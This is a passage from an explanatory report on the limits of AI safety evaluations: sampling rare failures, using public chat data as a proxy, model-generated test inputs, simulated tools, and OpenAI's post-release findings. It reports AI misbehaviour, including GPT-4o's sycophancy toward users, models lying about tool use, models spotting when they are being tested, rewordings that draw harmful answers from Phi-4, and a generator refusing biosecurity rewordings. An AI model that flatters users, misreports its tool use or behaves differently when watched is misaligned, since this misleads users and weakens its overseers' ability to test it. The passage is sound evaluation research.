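- It could not include requests that people would make only after a new model gave them new possibilities.

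Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but the people and tasks they remove may differ from those that remain. Even for the usage it covers, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues point out that a million conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 percent.

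Outside evaluators cannot use private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested about 100,000 WildChat conversations as a substitute. The predicted frequencies were off by a factor of roughly three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with using tools or carrying out long tasks, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds contain no more than two user messages, so they include few of the long tasks that people now give to models. More WildChat conversations would do little to fill this gap.

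### Generating inputs with a model

A model can write messages that nobody has sent yet, including ones too private or too dangerous to collect. It can also reword inputs already in the pool. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each harmful query without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. A pool may therefore contain the right question but lack the wording that produces a failure.

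The generator, Grok-3, refused to reword four queries related to biosecurity, so the researchers had to drop them. A generator that refuses dangerous topics leaves gaps where an evaluator may most need tests. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, which most outside evaluators cannot obtain.

Generated inputs also need to be realistic, because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the sessions from each type of ordinary evaluation as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

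They also measured the realism of generated material directly, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. In such sessions, the model's input includes its tools' responses. Because an unreleased model could cause damage with real tools, a second model simulated the tools by writing their responses. A third model acted as judge and had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator could consult the original session, the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge that was guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

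The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. The score also doesn't measure variety, so a generator that wrote the same convincing message every time could reach 50 percent too.

Good–Turing estimation can help check the variety of generated messages, because repeated runs of a generator with the same prompt are independent draws. If only one kind of message appears exactly once among 300 generated messages, about 0.3 percent of further output would belong to new kinds. The evaluator should then change the prompt or the generator instead of producing more messages. The estimate covers only what that generator can write with that prompt, not what real users might send.

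Simulated tools also limit what tests can show. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release. The system ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls. But tools that could change records returned invented responses, so the tests could not show how the real tools would respond, how long they would take or what lasting changes the agent would make.

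Failure rates on generated inputs reflect the generator's mix of inputs, not that of real usage, but they may still rank models well. Sheahan and Carroll compared results for 11 models on WildChat with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test scenarios, and found a rank correlation of 0.973. Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke rare and serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may partly reflect common faults such as invented facts. If so, the agreement between the rankings would be weak evidence that either method covers the rare failures.

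### Two gaps that OpenAI found after release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or excessively eager to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good but were not "broad or deep enough" to catch the behaviour. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, but the measurements did not show the problem in enough detail. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

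The trial with real users suggests that a lack of inputs was only part of the problem. The model was already answering ordinary messages, and some of its answers may well have been sycophantic, but nobody was scoring them for that. A larger pool of inputs would not have fixed this, so an evaluator needs to consider which behaviours the graders look for as well as which inputs the model receives.

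In the second case, the tests were too unlike the way people used the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. According to OpenAI, evaluations intended for models with shorter tasks may miss such behaviour, and a useful evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. An evaluator cannot build such an evaluation from a pool of short tasks, however carefully they select from it.

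OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. It concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour and recommends combining tests with limited, closely monitored release.

A limited release adds inputs to the pool that nobody had to think of, but the same probabilities of missing a failure apply. If monitors check 3,000 independent sessions and would recognise the failure, they have about a 95 percent chance of seeing one that occurs in one session in 1,000, but only about a 3 percent chance if it occurs in one session in 100,000. Both figures assume that the first users give the model the same kinds of task as later users, which is doubtful when the first users are the developer's own staff.
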